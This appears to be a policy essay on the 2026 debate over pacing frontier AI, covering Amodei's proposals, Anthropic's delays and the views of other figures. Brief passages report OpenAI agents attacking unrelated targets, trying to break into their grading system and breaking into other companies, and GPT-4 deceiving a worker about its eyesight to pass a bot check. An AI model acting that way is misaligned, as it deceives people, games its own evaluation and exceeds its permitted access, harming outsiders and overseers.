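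Anyone who declined in 2023 because nobody could check a pause had good reason to support the proposal to build tools for checking one. But so did people who disagreed about whether to use those tools. Someone who wanted to stop AI next year could sign, and so could someone who thought the ability to stop might be useful in an emergency. The companies' endorsement therefore shows that they accepted having a way to pause, but not when they would use it.

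Some signers wanted only a very mild slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Dean Ball, who wrote that most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate". Ball expected AI progress to speed up enormously as AI took over its own development, and he wanted it to speed up less.

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability may be developed in a given country or worldwide. Under that definition, a government could set the date years away, and a company already at the level below would have to wait. "Pacing" can therefore mean almost anything from slightly slower acceleration to a long pause on the most capable systems, which may be one reason it attracted so many supporters.

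### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting AI to slow down. He wrote that since about that summer it had been advancing "drastically faster", mostly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by OpenAI's runaway agents, which had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could hijack other people's computers, take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

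He also explained that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". But he called the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought that if a slowdown gained a year or two before AI became critically capable, researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk.

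The comparison with bacteria is partly right, because a researcher who wants to know why AI agents conspire to cheat needs agents that do it, and GPT-4 was a poor example. But the comparison goes too far. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that research on testing models was in its infancy, and researchers could have worked on that with the models they had.

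The extra time in 2023 could also have gone into work that doesn't require capable models, such as building a directory of AI chips or negotiating a treaty on inspections. Harack and colleagues estimated that reliable verification between governments would take about five years of serious work, and the lack of it is now a large part of why a worldwide pause looks so unlikely. But governments could have started this work without stopping any training runs, and six months would have covered only a small part of it.

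According to Amodei, a pause in 2023 would have been useless even if everyone had kept it, because nobody knew what to do with the time. He says this objection no longer holds. If he remembers his unpublished reasons correctly, this is the clearest change of mind among the researchers who declined the letter.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei set out three steps in September. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as its own employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as those governments' compliance could be verified. He stressed that pacing "does not mean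 halting model training or technical progress".

In the second part of the essay, on 30 November, Amodei also proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Lifland quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block a model's training, release or use inside the company if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

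Much of this resembles what FLI asked for in 2023, including outside audits and new regulators. Amodei leaves out the initial general pause, but his proposed law would still let an official order a lab to stop training a particular model, with no set end date. He and FLI now disagree mostly about who should have to stop and what should trigger it.

The speed limit, the newest part, is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human understanding what is going on. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

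Suppose that a lab needs 60 days to get from one model to the next when its newest model helps with the research. If the lab had to wait 14 days before using each new model, and all work stopped during the wait, each step would take 74 days, or 23 percent longer. But if the lab can carry on at half speed with its previous model, it gets seven days' worth of full-speed work done during the wait, and each step takes only 67 days. With a 90-day wait, each step would take 105 days.

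Lifland's group estimated the effect with a much more detailed model. They projected that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls these figures highly uncertain. He likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

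### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic has already taken some of these steps without waiting for a law or for its competitors. It committed to embedded evaluators in September and had begun working with them by the end of November. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model that "advances the frontier" in research meant to make future models more capable.

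Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it moved the run from November to January because the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Anthropic planned to use the weeks mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The Chinese reporter 杨 (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety, alignment and monitoring work, and has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

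These steps are better evidence than anything the lab heads have said, because Anthropic gave something up by taking them. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and 11 days later it told its new investors that its next model would be late. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

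The real loss is probably smaller, because the company's other research continues during the delay. Lifland's group rates the 14-day wait more highly. The group expects that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of office work by about four.

The delay also bears on the argument that no lab can slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", yet Anthropic judged that it could accept the delay and said it would postpone the run further if necessary. A six-month pause would have been four times as long, and the company plainly doesn't think it could manage that alone. But the six-week delay suggests that a lab near the front has some room to slow down, and that lab heads who talk as if any delay would be fatal are exaggerating.

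### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In the essay where he announced the delay, Amodei wrote that he still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believed people could build it safely.

Six days later he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that if a pause were "truly global" and verifiable, and China took part, "then yes, we should do it". He thought the chances were very low, especially of making it last, "but we should try". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post at length.

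Anthropic's CEO seemed to contradict himself within a week by calling a pause undesirable and also saying that people should try to bring one about. His three reasons against a pause show how he might reconcile these views. His concern that an authoritarian state would get there first would not apply to a pause that included China. The other two reasons would still apply, because patients would wait longer for cures and there is less need to stop if people can already build AI safely. He must think that the time gained outweighs these objections. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026), he said that a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for work on safety.

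So when Amodei wrote "undesirable", he was presumably thinking of the pauses he considers likely, in which China does not pause. The word was still misleading, because a reader of the November essay would have concluded that he opposed pausing as such, and the December post shows that he doesn't. He may also have changed his view slightly between the two, because critics, including Lifland, attacked that sentence the day after he published it.

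His support for a global pause doesn't require him, as a lab head, to plan for one, because it is very unlikely to happen. He expects democracies to slow their own companies by law instead, while export controls on chips, better security and a crackdown on distillation hold China back enough to make that possible. He thinks China might also slow itself down a bit, because the Communist Party would see AI as a threat to its power. The two sides might agree on hotlines for incidents and on banning the most horrific military uses.

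This plan treats China mainly as a rival to be slowed down, which may hinder the treaty Amodei says people should try for. Chinese officials who see Washington tighten its chip controls to gain time may not believe that it wants a joint pause, though they have more reason to agree to one if they are falling behind. Amodei's objection in December 2026 is about feasibility and comes with stated conditions, so anyone can check whether he keeps to his position if those conditions are ever met.

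### Altman, Musk and the White House

Reuters reports that Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay. In early December, Altman said humanity was on the eve of the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding, and he backed limits on AI's capabilities, according to a headline in International Business Times.

Altman has changed less than Amodei. In May 2023 he wanted licences and safety standards, and he and his colleagues at OpenAI suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capabilities. An agreed speed limit in 2026 is much the same idea. His record therefore supports the view that he objected to the letter's design, which is more or less what he told the Senate when he said its frame was wrong. The weakness in his case is that he mostly supports limits that somebody else would have to impose. OpenAI did stop training in July 2026, but only after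 its agents had broken into other companies.

Musk, by contrast, signed the 2023 pause letter when his new AI company was far behind, but did not sign the call for a ban on superintelligence when the company was competing near the front. That fits the suspicion that he wanted the pause so he could catch up. But in September 2026 he endorsed a slowdown that would apply to his own company too, so commercial interest doesn't explain everything he did.

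The White House has supported monitoring the labs more than slowing them down. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that it has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both would be useful in a pause, since a government checking on a rival needs people inside the labs and somebody to call. But the administration turned down the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, which they say they need before they can agree on a speed limit. Without the exemption or a new law, each company has to decide alone how far to slow down.

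### Who should set the pace

Many people who want a slowdown don't want the labs to run it. According to 观察者网, Hinton told PBS in November that it was absurd to let AI companies regulate themselves. He said the companies' owners are also the ones advising the government, and they tell it not to slow them down. Not all of them still do this. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton was pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology.

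Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is harder on Anthropic. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which his company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that to lead that race, Anthropic also has to race toward superintelligence, which makes its competitors hurry too. He thinks its best practices are still "woefully inadequate" and don't justify speeding up the others. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a company has more influence on safety when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

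The six-week delay illustrates the critics' concern. Anthropic itself decided that its security wasn't good enough, chose how long to wait, and will decide when it is ready. The embedded evaluators can examine the evidence and report their findings, but Amodei's description of their job does not include the power to stop a training run, even if they disagreed with a decision to resume in January.

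Amodei agrees that voluntary steps aren't enough, so he wants a law. He also wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and he thinks states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz supports both points. These positions count against the idea that Anthropic is asking for regulation merely to protect itself, since a company with that aim would prefer one lenient federal law and immunity for anyone who follows it.

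Lifland supports letting government officials block a model, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. But he points out that nobody can yet measure those risks well, so any decision to block a model will be a contested judgment call. His group would prefer a cap on the computing power companies can use for AI research. Officials could enforce a cap without proving that a particular model is dangerous. But it would also slow down companies whose models are harmless, which was one of Altman's complaints about the pause letter.
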